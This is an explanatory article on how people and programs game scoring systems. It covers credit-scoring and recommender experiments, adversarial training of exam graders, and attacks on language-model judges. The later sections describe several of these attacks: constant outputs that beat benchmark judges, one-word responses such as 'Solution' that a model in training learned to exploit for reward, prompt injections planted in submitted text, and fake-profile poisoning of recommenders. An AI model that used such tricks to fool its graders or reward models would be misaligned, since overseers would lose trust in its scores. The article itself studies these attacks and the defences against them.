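Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. If the operator had also switched to the manipulation-aware rule, error would have risen by only 9.3%. Both figures use the secret standard rule as the baseline. Compared with its own secret version, the manipulation-aware rule's error rose by 11%. The 2023 revision of an earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018), reported smaller losses of 17% for the standard rule and 6% for the manipulation-aware one.

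When both rules were public, the manipulation-aware rule had an 11% smaller error than the standard rule, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). The advantage remained when the researchers counted only people they had never paid to change the behaviours in the rule. For the income challenge alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be chance. A small difference is not surprising there, because the formula implies that a typical person could add only about 5 cents to a payout of more than $3 by gaming the standard income rule.

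The researchers' model was better at ranking rules than at predicting their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64, and $4.02 for the manipulation-aware rule, close to the actual $4.13. The training apparently worked by avoiding rules that might fail badly, which doesn't require predicting exactly how large the error would be.

Ghalme and colleagues found in simulations that hiding a rule built to withstand gaming increased its error, an effect called the price of opacity. In Nairobi, the manipulation-aware rule instead made smaller errors when it was secret, probably because payouts rose gradually with behaviour. A participant who misjudged the rule lost a few shillings, whereas a loan applicant who stops just short of a secret cut-off loses the whole loan.

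### How far the Kenyan results reach

The experiment gives strong evidence that ordinary people will game a rule they can see, and that measuring how hard this is for them can reduce the damage. It is less clear how large the benefit would be in other systems, because the researchers favoured traits for which the two methods gave clearly different rules. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules more sensitive to manipulation than average, so the benefit for a typical rule could be smaller.

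The rules were also simple, with at most three behaviours each so that participants could read them on a small screen. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so the rules made large errors even without gaming. The same amount of gaming would have increased a more accurate rule's error by a larger percentage.

The average payout was around $4, similar in size to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time. But participants didn't have to repay the money or risk being refused credit later for gaming the app. Each challenge lasted less than a week, which left little time to practise or trade advice. A lender's customers have months, and the most determined can do far more harm than the typical participant did. Björkegren and colleagues recount a Bloomberg report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took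 $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Few operators will pay thousands of people to reveal how hard their behaviour is to change. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tested a cheaper method, asking people to guess. They described the rewards to 171 respondents, mostly online workers, who predicted how much a typical Kenyan would change each behaviour. The guesses implied that calls were only 1.4 times as hard to change as texts, compared with about 14 times in the experiment.

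Even so, in simulations of a disclosed income rule, training with the guessed costs gave about four fifths of the benefit of training with the measured costs. It gave no benefit for intelligence, the other trait the researchers tried. Some respondents also spotted loopholes without prompting. One pointed out that if a call costs 4 cents a minute and the app pays 2 cents a second, two friends can leave a line open all day.

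### Listeners who train their recommendations

People in Nairobi gamed a rule for money, but users of a recommender have a different incentive, because what they do now affects what the system shows them later. Recommenders usually treat a click or a "like" as a sign of what the user thinks of an item. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether these responses also depend on what the user believes about the algorithm.

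In their model, a naive user responds to each item in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment, while a strategic user chooses the responses that give the highest total enjoyment over all the items to come. Suppose playing a guilty-pleasure song to the end is worth 3 to a strategic listener. She expects the next five songs to be similar ones worth 1 each if she plays it, and better ones worth 2 each if she skips it. Playing it gives her 3 + 5 = 8 and skipping it gives her 10, so she skips a song she likes, and the platform will probably conclude that she dislikes it.

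Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. They told the other half that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical preferences, and did not mention recommendations. Everyone first listened as they normally would. Before a second session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The researchers controlled which songs people heard, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the algorithm's recommendations.

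People who read that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it relied mainly on listening time. The descriptions also changed how much listening time varied from song to song.

Participants who expected recommendations behaved differently from those who did not on almost every measure. They may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, and a description that mentions the like button may remind people to press it, but reminders alone would not explain differences on so many measures. The effect was not confined to a few very active users, and it also appeared among older participants, who might be expected to know less about algorithms.

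Participants used an unfamiliar player for a short session and were told how the algorithm worked, which real platforms seldom explain so plainly. The experiment shows that listeners will adapt when they have a belief about the algorithm and a reason to care. The study's only evidence of how much they do so on Spotify or TikTok is self-reported, with nearly half of participants saying they definitely behaved strategically on the platforms they used.

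These listeners meet the definition of gaming, since they change the data the system receives while their taste stays the same. Unlike the participants in Nairobi, they want the system to reach the right answer, but they can still mislead the operator. Data from people steering one algorithm may poorly predict how they would behave under another, so a platform that trains a new recommender on old clicks may learn tactics that people will drop once the algorithm changes.

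### How people misjudge a rule

Most of the theory assumes that people make the best possible response to a rule. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, gave participants a scoring rule with stated weights and found that they consistently departed from the best response. They tended to underestimate the importance of the most important feature and overestimate that of the least important one. The bias grew when the rule had more features or more unequal weights. When the weights were similar, some people put too much effort into whichever feature had started lower.

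Such mistakes can affect people on both sides of a cut-off. Suppose a school admits applicants who score at least 70, with the exam counting for 80% and homework for 20%, but applicants act as if the weights were 60% and 40%. Someone with 50 on the exam and 100 for homework believes she has 70 and makes no effort, when her real score is 60. Someone with 80 and 30 already has 70 but believes he has 60, so he works for points he doesn't need. Other applicants will work to raise their scores but do too little to get in, or more than they need to.

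Ebrahimi and colleagues show that users' mistakes in gaming a system can help or hurt its designer, depending on who makes which mistake. The designer gains when unqualified people stop short of passing. But if qualified people stop short while unqualified people overshoot and pass, the designer does worse than with perfectly rational applicants.

Explaining the rule better doesn't always help users. In *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms* (Hagenbach and Salas, 2025), participants chose what to reveal about themselves to an algorithm that would guess one of their characteristics, and they wanted the guess to be wrong. Some of them learned how the algorithm worked, which helped them notice connections between characteristics that they would otherwise have missed. But it also led them to overthink, and on balance they chose the best strategy less often.

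In Nairobi, by contrast, disclosure made people better at gaming, probably largely because the tasks were different. A participant in Nairobi could move a slider and read off the payout, while a participant in Hagenbach and Salas's experiment had to work out whether her combination of characteristics was common. Disclosing a rule therefore seems to help people game it a lot when it tells them what to do, as a calculator does, but may help little when it only describes the method in general terms.

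Some researchers have begun to build such biases into training. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) replace the rational user with one who follows prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. This user feels costs more strongly than equal benefits, judges results against a personal reference point, and misjudges probabilities. A designer who expects rational gaming can therefore guard against changes that people never make (over-defence) or plan for smaller changes than people actually make (under-defence).

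Lv and colleagues tested their method on synthetic and real datasets with simulated users, so their results show what would happen if people had these biases, not how common the biases are among people who game real systems. The Kenyan approach avoids part of this problem by measuring what people do when paid, whatever their reasons. But participants saw only one reward at a time during the weeks used to measure costs, so they could not misjudge the relative weights of several features.

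### Why people do it

Listeners in Cen and colleagues' survey gave different reasons for steering their recommendations. Some ignored things they liked because they expected the platform to show them too much of the same. Others did not want the algorithm to pigeonhole them. They browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. A sizeable group said they did none of this, and some of them had no wish to manipulate the algorithm. Self-reports like these are good evidence of how people justify what they do, but weaker evidence of how often they do it.

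Borrowers have a more direct motive. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by the organisation FSD Kenya, in which people in Kenya and Tanzania named qualifying for larger digital loans as one of their top five reasons for keeping savings in mobile money accounts. Whether this is gaming depends on whether the savings stay there. A borrower who keeps her savings is better able to repay, so she deserves the higher limit. If she withdraws the money as soon as the limit rises, she has improved her record but not her ability to repay.

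Ebrahimi and colleagues cite research by Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017) on Uber drivers who coordinated when they logged on and off to influence surge pricing, in which an algorithm raises fares when passengers outnumber available drivers. Drivers who log off together create an apparent shortage, and can log back on once the fare has gone up.

People who make videos, music or posts depend on recommenders for their audience. Cen and colleagues cite research showing that creators adapt the type of content they make and how often they publish it. Some of these changes are ordinary responses to an audience. Others are gaming, because they lead the algorithm to recommend the content more but do nothing for the audience. Upload counts alone cannot distinguish the two.

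### Cheating or a fair answer

Whether people are gaming a system is a separate question from whether they are to blame for it. The man with 30 SIM cards and the listener who skips a favourite song both change what a system observes, but he took a lender's money, while she was trying to get better recommendations from a service meant to provide them.

The case against gaming is strongest where it harms other people. Björkegren and colleagues report that several digital lenders restricted lending after borrowers manipulated their systems, a restriction that would also have shut out honest applicants. Milli and colleagues showed that qualified people also lose out when a designer raises a cut-off to compensate for gaming.

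Burrell and colleagues argue that gaming can give people some control, and the features in the Kenyan data show why that argument has force. A lender who scored people on battery level might predict repayment slightly better, but an applicant could reasonably object that her battery has nothing to do with her honesty. She can keep her phone plugged in without lying or breaking a promise. This defence doesn't cover someone who invents an identity or borrows money with no intention of repaying it.

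Organised action by users is harder to judge. A single driver who logs off loses fares and barely affects the price, so the tactic works only if many drivers log off together. Drivers can defend it as withholding labour from a company that sets prices by a formula they cannot see or negotiate. Passengers might answer that the shortage is artificial and that they pay for it. Unlike an open strike, the tactic also depends on the system treating coordinated logoffs as separate decisions.

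Drivers who log off together act in lockstep, and so do a hundred fake accounts run by one fraudster. An operator monitoring usage cannot tell from the timing alone whether a real person is behind each account, or whether those people have a legitimate complaint. If the operator penalises every coordinated group, it will sometimes penalise people who are protesting.

Some users also game a system because they have no better way to say what they want. A listener who hides her taste to avoid getting too many similar songs might stop if she could ask for fewer of them directly. Similarly, borrowers might have less reason to game a lender's system if the lender told them what counts and gave them a way to dispute it. European data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

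In the Kenyan experiment, full disclosure of the rule, with a formula and a calculator, reduced accuracy by about 9% when the rule accounted for gaming. Where the loss is that small, the usual argument for secrecy is weaker, and users who can see the rule have less basis for claiming that gaming was their only possible response.

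## Laboratory tests of automated graders trained on known tricks

The Nairobi researchers could measure how hard it was for people to send one more text message and adjust their rule to match. Exam answers have no comparable unit of effort. Writing three diagnoses takes a student a few seconds longer than writing one, and estimating that effort would be almost useless for designing a grader. Designers can instead list the known tricks and train the grader on examples of each.

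### How adversarial training works

For a medical exam, the procedure could go like this:

1. List the gaming strategies, such as copying words from the question or giving several diagnoses.
2. Generate examples of each. A program can pick words from the question at random, for instance, and a language model can write a summary of the case.
3. Label every example with the mark it deserves, which here is almost always "wrong".
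4. Mix the examples with real answers that people have marked, and retrain the grader on the mixture.
5. Test it on real answers, on new examples of the tricks in its training data, and on a held-out strategy.

A grader can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a grader that marked every answer wrong would resist every trick and fail only on the real answers. New examples of a familiar trick test whether the grader has learned the trick or just memorised the training examples. The held-out strategy represents tricks that students might come up with later.

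*Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, from the American testing organisation ETS, describes a way to measure how susceptible an automated grader is to a trick. The tester scores a set of responses, changes each one as a student using the trick would, scores them again, and calculates the susceptibility from the two sets of scores.

In the simplest form of adversarial training, the designer chooses the grader f that minimises

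R(f) + λ[R₁(f) + R₂(f) + … + R_K(f)].

R(f) is the grader's average loss on real answers, where the loss is a penalty for giving the wrong mark. The list has K strategies, and R₁(f) is the average loss on examples of the first, R₂(f) on examples of the second, and so on. The weight λ sets how much these examples count compared with the real answers. If a designer simply adds the examples to the training data, their weight depends on how many there are.

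The worst-case version needs no list. The designer decides what changes people could make to an answer, and minimises

(1/n) Σ max L(x′, y_i, f).

Here n is the number of real answers, y_i is the mark that answer x_i deserves, and L is the loss. The maximum is over every x′ that an allowed change to x_i could produce. Training alternates between finding the change that the current grader handles worst and adjusting the grader to handle it better.

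Suppose each training example contains two or three diagnoses, and a student writes five. The first formula has no term for a list of five, so the designer has to hope that the grader generalises. The second formula covers a list of five if the allowed changes include adding any number of diagnoses. But nobody can try every possible text, so in practice the training covers only the changes that the search finds.

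An allowed change must also not alter the mark the answer deserves. Under the exam's guidelines, a student who adds the right diagnosis to a wrong one still deserves no credit, so the label "wrong" remains accurate. But a student who adds wrong diagnoses to the right one no longer deserves credit, and a designer who kept the old label would teach the grader to reward lists of diagnoses.

Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, which trains a model on people's predicted responses, also recalculates the changed examples for every candidate rule. It picks the change that is best for the person, while the worst-case formula picks the one that causes the largest error. These are often the same change when the student's answer is wrong, but when the answer is correct, the change that causes the largest error is one that makes the grader reject it, which no student would want. Training against such changes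 may help honest students who misspell a word, but it does not help prevent gaming.

### The medical exam study

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues carried out the whole procedure on a real exam grader. Most of them work at the National Board of Medical Examiners, an American developer of medical exams. They used 36,735 responses from 24,235 students to 71 short-answer questions in an end-of-semester exam for medical schools in the United States and Canada. The grader, ACTA, gives a response the same mark as the most similar answer already scored, but only if the two are similar enough.

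The researchers took their tricks from Baldwin and colleagues (2025), who had tried six on a grader of the same type. Five tricks used only the question, by copying words from it or summarising it, and earned a mark between 6% and 16% of the time. The sixth, listing several answers of which one was correct, worked 57% of the time.

For the new study, the researchers simulated three strategies: words copied from the question, a summary of the case written by ChatGPT, and a mixture of correct and plausible wrong diagnoses. This produced far more text than they could use, so they kept a random 5%. The sample contained 14,657 answers made of copied words, 573 summaries and 584 mixtures. They labelled them all as wrong, although three happened to match real correct answers exactly.

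They then ran two experiments. In the first, the grader trained on 70% of the examples of every strategy, together with real answers, and the researchers tested it on the rest. In the second, it trained on two strategies and faced the third as a held-out strategy. The false positive rates (wrong answers marked right) were:

| Gaming strategy | No adversarial training | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two |
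|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Several answers | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

The grader did as well on real answers as it had before. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of correct answers it accepts, stayed at about 0.98 out of 1.

A fall from 43.5% to 4.1% is large enough to change what a student should do. A student who thinks three diagnoses are equally likely has a one in three chance of a mark if she picks one. The simulated lists did better than that with the original grader, but with the retrained grader she would do much better to pick one. A student with no idea of the answer still has a reason to copy words, because if wrong answers carry no penalty, even a 1.7% chance of a mark is better than leaving the space blank.

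### Tricks the grader had not seen

The results for strategies left out of training are mixed. Training on copied words and summaries made the grader much better at rejecting lists of answers, and summaries also succeeded much less often when they were the strategy left out. When copied words were left out, however, they succeeded slightly more often than before any adversarial training.

The number of training examples may explain some of this. Copied words made up more than 90% of the simulated answers. When the researchers left them out, the grader had 1,157 manipulated examples to learn from, compared with more than 15,000 in each of the other two cases. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of an unfamiliar trick from that of less training data.

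Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues conclude that training on strong tricks, which fool the untrained grader most often, protects it better than training on weak ones. Their figures do not support this well. Listing several answers was the strongest trick, yet training on it together with summaries did not protect the grader against copied words. Training on the two weaker tricks produced the largest fall in a held-out strategy's success rate, from 43.5% to 6.7%. A proper test would train the grader on one strategy at a time.

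Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. In the first experiment, the test set contained only about 175 lists of answers, and the grader marked about seven of them right. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. That range includes the 6.7% for the held-out case, so it isn't clear that training on lists helped the grader reject them. The test set had thousands of examples of copied words, so the gap there between 1.7% and 6.7% is real.

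The second experiment tested the grader on new tricks, using questions it had already seen. The researchers describe splitting the data by response and by strategy, and do not mention holding out any questions. An exam board that adds questions every year would want to know whether the protection extends to new ones, especially since some questions seem easier to game than others. When the researchers plotted the answers to two questions by similarity, the manipulated answers to one were mixed in with the correct answers, while those to the other were mostly separate.

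An exam board can also put a separate check in front of the grader without changing the grader itself. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) describes such a check for *e-rater*, ETS's essay grader. The check looks for the output of Babel, a program that writes nonsense essays. The article warns that this is just one type of gaming strategy, and urges developers to measure a wider range of writing skills so that tools like Babel have fewer weaknesses to exploit. Measuring more skills goes further than adding tricks to a list, because an essay that scores well on a fuller set of skills is more likely to be good.

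### Several graders together, and GPT-4

Different models make different mistakes, so combining them might catch more tricks. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues trained four other language models in the same way, all built on scientific or medical text, and combined their marks with ACTA's. They did this by majority vote and by ridge regression, which learns how much weight to give each model and keeps the weights from growing too large.

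Ridge regression was slightly better overall. With all three strategies in training, it reduced the false positive rates to 1.4% for copied words, 2.9% for summaries and 3.5% for lists. When a strategy was held out of training, the rates were 4.0%, 2.9% and 6.8%. The combination helped with copied words, where adversarial training alone had failed, but not with held-out lists, where the rate was 6.7% for ACTA alone and 7.6% for the majority vote.

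The researchers also asked GPT-4 to mark answers without any adversarial training. The test used only 100 answers of each type, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Given the question and the response, GPT-4 wrongly accepted 11% of the answers made of copied words, 3% of the summaries and 1% of the lists. Against ACTA, by contrast, lists had been the most successful trick and copied words the least successful.

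GPT-4's explanations of its marks suggest why. It sometimes worked out the diagnosis itself from a few words copied from the question and gave the student credit for it. For example, it accepted "Man on anti-malaria drugs shows signs of hemolysis" where the correct answer was haemolysis due to G6PD deficiency, an inherited enzyme disorder that the student had not mentioned. A grader that only compares answers with one another can't make this mistake, because it has no medical knowledge.

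GPT-4 was less reliable with honest students, marking 93% of real answers correctly. Its errors included rejecting answers with small spelling mistakes and accepting vague ones such as "heart disease". An exam board would have to weigh these errors against its success with lists, of which it accepted one in 100. ACTA accepted about seven in 175 after training, but the samples are too small to show which was better.

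### Honest answers that look like tricks

For the Guillain-Barré question, the study lists two correct answers, "Guillain-Barré syndrome" and "acute immune-mediated polyneuropathy". A careful student might write both. These are two names for one diagnosis, but the answer looks like a list of guesses, so a grader trained to reject lists might reject it too. The F1 score on real answers is some evidence that this doesn't happen often. But it is an average over thousands of mostly ordinary answers, so it could be high even if the grader often misjudges the few unusual ones.

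Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues raise the same worry about non-native speakers and other students whose wording differs from the majority's, but they do not report error rates for these groups. To check, an exam board could collect honest answers that resemble each trick, have people mark them, and include them in both the training data and the test.

The study simulated cheating with tricks that came from the researchers and a chatbot, and all of the answers came from one exam in one subject. Real students might copy the most telling words from a question instead of random ones, or list two diagnoses where the simulation used more. They might also change their methods once they learned that lists no longer worked.

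*LLM-Based Approaches for Detecting Gaming the System in Self-Explanation* (Zhang, Baker and McLaren, 2025) studied real gaming by students in a mathematics learning game that asked them to explain their reasoning. It compared two ways of detecting answers that students had written to get past the question. Comparing numerical representations of the sentences worked better than prompting a language model, and it flagged students more cautiously. Students who gamed more also learned less, which is consistent with the detectors having found something real, although a correlation can't show that the gaming caused the poor learning.

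### Training against a learned attacker

All of these graders trained on tricks that people had thought of, but a designer can also train a scoring system against a second program that looks for tricks. *Counter-Empirical Attacking based on Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Time-Relevant Scoring System* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) does this for a cloud computing platform that several teams share. The teams request quotas of processor cores to run their work, and the platform tends to favour teams with high scores. The score is a weighted sum of several measures of past behaviour, such as how much of its quota a team has used.

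The platform had no record of which teams deserved high scores, so ordinary training was impossible. But the designers had rules for how the score should move. For example, it should rise when a team uses more of its quota and fall when a team asks for more quota. An attacking program learned by trial and error to find sequences of actions that made the score break these rules, such as a request for more quota that raised the score. The program received a larger reward the further the score moved in the wrong direction.

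After each round of attacks, a second program adjusted the weights and other settings of the score to make the reward as small as possible, and then the attacker trained again. This is the worst-case formula in another form:

min over Φ of max over θ of v(Φ, θ),

where Φ stands for the settings of the score, θ for the attacker's behaviour, and v for the reward that the attacker collects. An exact solution would take far too long to compute, so Sun and colleagues alternated between the two programs for 20 rounds.

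The attacker learned to split large quota requests into several small ones. It also built up a record of good behaviour and then suddenly used very little of its quota, which tests whether a good history protects a team for too long.

Without restrictions, an attacker of this kind drifts into behaviour that no user would show. Real teams asked for quota in about 1.5% of time steps, but an unrestricted attacker did so in 33%. Sun and colleagues reduced this to 10% by penalising the attacker for departing from the records of real users. The score produced without this penalty was the worst of the versions they compared at separating good users from bad ones. Training mainly against attacks that no user would make may make a system less accurate without making it any safer.

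Later versions of the score gave smaller rewards to attackers from every round, including those that had trained against earlier versions. In another test, the researchers hand-labelled 50 very good and 50 very bad user histories and ranked them together. The top 20 included 17 good users, compared with 13 with equal weights. For a simplified bank credit score they built from public data, the figures were 15 and 11. These are small samples of extreme cases, and no real user tried to game either score.

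A learned attacker can find combinations of actions that nobody had listed, but it only looks for violations of the designer's rules, which can be incomplete just as a list of tricks can. For example, a team could run pointless jobs to use up its quota, and its score would rise as the rules require. The attacker would get no reward for finding this, so the training would never correct it.

### Constant answers that beat good ones

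The medical study used GPT-4 as a judge. Developers use language models as judges to mark answers, rank AI models on benchmarks and provide rewards when training other models. The vague answers that Khatore and colleagues tried mostly failed against such judges, but other tricks have worked much better.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, an automated judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The model's score is how often the judge prefers its answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model", a program that gives the same output to every instruction. Outputs that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the comparisons. An output designed to confuse the judge had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's usual correction for length. The best verified score from a genuine model at the time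 was 57.5%.

The same approach also beat or roughly matched the best genuine models on two other benchmarks. The researchers designed the output without using the benchmarks' own instructions, so keeping those instructions secret would not have prevented the attack. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the attack relied on how it processed the material it was comparing. A person reading the output would have seen at once that it answered nothing. The result shows how much a score can differ from the quality of the answers when nobody reads them, but it is poor evidence about current judges.

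### One word that passes for an answer

Much simpler outputs can also fool automated graders. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges that receive a question, a correct reference answer and a response, and assess whether the response agrees with the reference. The researchers found the weakness by accident when a model they were training with such a judge began to write little more than "Solution" or "Thought process:" and was still rewarded. In that case an AI model was exploiting its own training, but a person could use the same text to fool a judge of this type.

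The researchers tested each judge with ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in several languages. They used five sets of questions, three of them in mathematics. Any "yes" from a judge was a false positive. The table shows each judge's average false positive rate and its highest rate for any single response on one set of questions.

| Judge | Average | Worst |
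|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on ordinary judging examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on the same examples and 20,000 empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Zhao and colleagues built the last judge by adversarial training. They started with 160,000 judged responses published by other researchers and picked 20,000 of the questions at random. They had a language model write a step-by-step solution to each, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it as wrong. A typical example is just a statement that we need to find the mode, median and average to solve the problem. They trained the judge on all 180,000 examples, so one in nine was an opening sentence with no solution after it.

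The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because the two judges started from the same model and differed mainly in the added examples. Those examples cut the average rate from 1.1% to 0.1% and the worst rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. Most of the drop in the average rate, however, came from ordinary training on the judging task, which had already lowered it from 12.6% in the original model to 1.1%.

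The protection extended a little beyond the training examples. The researchers removed any examples that matched one of the ten test responses, and none of the training examples was a lone punctuation mark. On the set of questions where the ordinary judge had the most trouble, retraining still reduced the error rate from 11.0% to 2.9% for a colon and from 11.5% to 0.1% for a blank space.

The judge also did not become noticeably harsher on genuine answers. On 500 responses that the researchers marked themselves, its agreement with them was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the judge without the added examples, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was slightly less accurate on a public test of judges (94.5% against 95.0%) but more accurate on a harder version of that test (84.4% against 82.5%).

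These responses were all short and contained no answer, which makes them about the easiest kind of trick to label and learn. The study does not show whether the retrained judge would resist a long, confident, wrong solution. Zhao and colleagues left for future work the study of phrases that come late in the reasoning, such as a claim to have checked the result. They also easily found new phrases by automatically searching for ones similar to those already known. One of these, "mental process", fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of primary-school arithmetic problems.

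### Judges that answer the question themselves

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a weakness that could explain why a large model would accept a colon as the solution to a mathematics problem. A judge may solve the problem itself instead of assessing the response, and according to the survey, larger models do this more. GPT-4 seems to have done the same in the medical study when it credited students with diagnoses they had never made.

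Some of Zhao and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. When they hid the question and showed the judge only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5 72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on primary-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions. They recommend leaving out the question for mathematics, but warn that judges in other subjects often need it. In the medical study, GPT-4 did best overall with the question and no sample answers, so hiding the question is not a general remedy.

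Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably reduce false positives. It lowered the average false positive rate for Qwen2.5 72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the rate for the 7B version from 12.6% to 40.4%. An operator also cannot just choose a smaller model. The smallest in the family had the lowest false positive rate, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with GPT-4o's only slightly more often than chance. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters offered the best compromise.

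### Instructions planted in the text

In prompt injection, a person who submits text to a language model includes an instruction to the model, such as a request for a high mark. Some authors have hidden such instructions in real academic papers. Prompt injection does not work on a grader like ACTA, which only measures similarity and does not follow instructions.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often attacks of this type succeeded against several judges, with 200 trials for each model across four tasks. They succeeded 73.8% of the time against a version of Google's Gemma with 4 billion parameters and 72.3% against one with 27 billion, so the much larger model was hardly any safer. The rates for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus ranged from 25.3% to 45.7%. Those two models are not recent, so the figures may overstate the risk with the best current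 ones. The figures also measure resistance to one fixed set of attacks, a limitation stated in the paper.

Adversarial training against planted instructions follows the same steps as before. The developer puts an instruction into an essay, web page or email, asks the model to do something with the text, and labels as correct the response the model would have given without the instruction. The model learns to treat the planted instruction as part of the material.

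Training examples for an automated grader are easy to label, because an answer should never tell the grader what to do. Labelling is much harder for an AI assistant that reads documents and acts on them, because a user may want it to follow instructions in the text, such as the installation steps on a web page or the requests in an email. The correct label depends on what the user asked for and whether she would approve of the action. If the training examples are too simple, the assistant may learn to ignore every instruction in a document, and users will find it less useful.

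A low success rate for known attacks is also weak evidence that the model will resist someone who studies the defence before choosing an attack. Such attackers have defeated many published defences. A fair test therefore lets the attacker respond to the retrained model, as Sun and colleagues did in their simulation, instead of replaying the examples the developer already had.

It is also difficult to measure whether an attack succeeded, because many researchers use another language model to decide. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against human reviewers and found that, on average, the judges did no better than a coin flip at deciding whether a model under attack had produced harmful output. The paper concludes that some reported improvements in attacks come from the judges' mistakes. It also warns that some defences make a model produce meaningless text in response to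 unsafe requests, which may confuse a judge even more.

The studies of ACTA and of empty answers largely avoid this problem, because the researchers built responses they knew to be wrong and could count every acceptance as an error. That works for a colon or a string of copied words, but somebody has to read an essay that is partly good and partly padding to decide what score it deserves.

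## Laboratory tests of fake profiles in recommender systems

A recommender system learns from all its users, unlike an automated grader, which judges each answer separately. Anyone who can open accounts can therefore change what other people see. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of people with similar histories.

In the simplest version, the system finds the people whose past ratings are closest to a user's own and averages their ratings of an item she has not tried. Suppose her five nearest neighbours rate a blender 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2. The mean is 2.4, so the system will not recommend it. The seller then creates fake profiles that rate other products much as she does and give the blender 5. If three of them replace three of her neighbours, leaving a 2 and a 3, the prediction becomes

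(2 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 4.0.

The seller never changed anything in her account. He needed very few profiles because only her five nearest neighbours affect her recommendations, and the same three profiles can become neighbours of everyone else who shares her tastes.

Matrix factorisation, a common later method, represents each user and each item as a vector, a short list of numbers. To predict how much a user will like an item, it multiplies the matching numbers in their two vectors and adds up the results. Training adjusts the vectors until the predictions fit past behaviour. LightGCN, a recommender that researchers often use in these tests, also blends each user's vector with those of the items that user chose and of other users who chose the same items. Fake profiles affect both methods, even though neither looks up neighbours. Training treats the fake profiles as ordinary users and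 moves the promoted item's vector closer to those of the real users they imitate.

### Four classic attacks

A fake profile contains a target item, which the attacker wants to promote or bury, and filler items that make the profile look normal. It may also contain selected items, which make it resemble particular users. In a push attack the target gets the highest possible rating, and in a nuke attack the lowest. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, describe the standard versions:

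- Random: the fillers get random ratings centred on the average for the whole system.
- Average: each filler gets a rating close to that item's own average, so the profile agrees with more people.
- Bandwagon: the profile also gives top marks to very popular items, which many real users have rated too.
- Segment: the profile gives top marks to items that one group likes, such as horror films, and low marks to the fillers, so that it influences mainly that group.

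These attacks require little knowledge of the system. But attackers build every profile by the same method, so the fakes tend to resemble one another more than real users do, and detectors can use this similarity to identify them.

### Choosing fake data by its effect

Newer attacks replace the recipe with two-level optimisation. The attacker looks for the fake data X̂ that minimises

L_attack(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L_train(X, θ) + L_train(X̂, θ).

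X is the real data, θ stands for the recommender's parameters, and L_train is its ordinary training loss. L_attack is low when the target item ranks high for the people the attacker wants to reach. In the first part of the formula, the attacker chooses fake data, taking into account the second part, in which the operator retrains on real and fake data together. The attacker therefore simulates how the operator's model will respond to the fake data, which reverses Levanon and Rosenfeld's setup, where the designer simulated how people would respond to a rule.

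An attacker cannot retrain a shop's recommender, so he trains a substitute on whatever data he can get. He adds some fake profiles, retrains the substitute, calculates which changes to the profiles would move the target item up in the recommendations, and repeats. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that such an attack worked when the attacker knew only part of the data and nothing about the real model's structure. The attack also remained effective against a detector based on rating scores.

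### Promoting one item through another

Experiments have typically given the attacker at least 1% of all accounts, which would be 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that tried to promote items using 0.1% or 0.05% of accounts.

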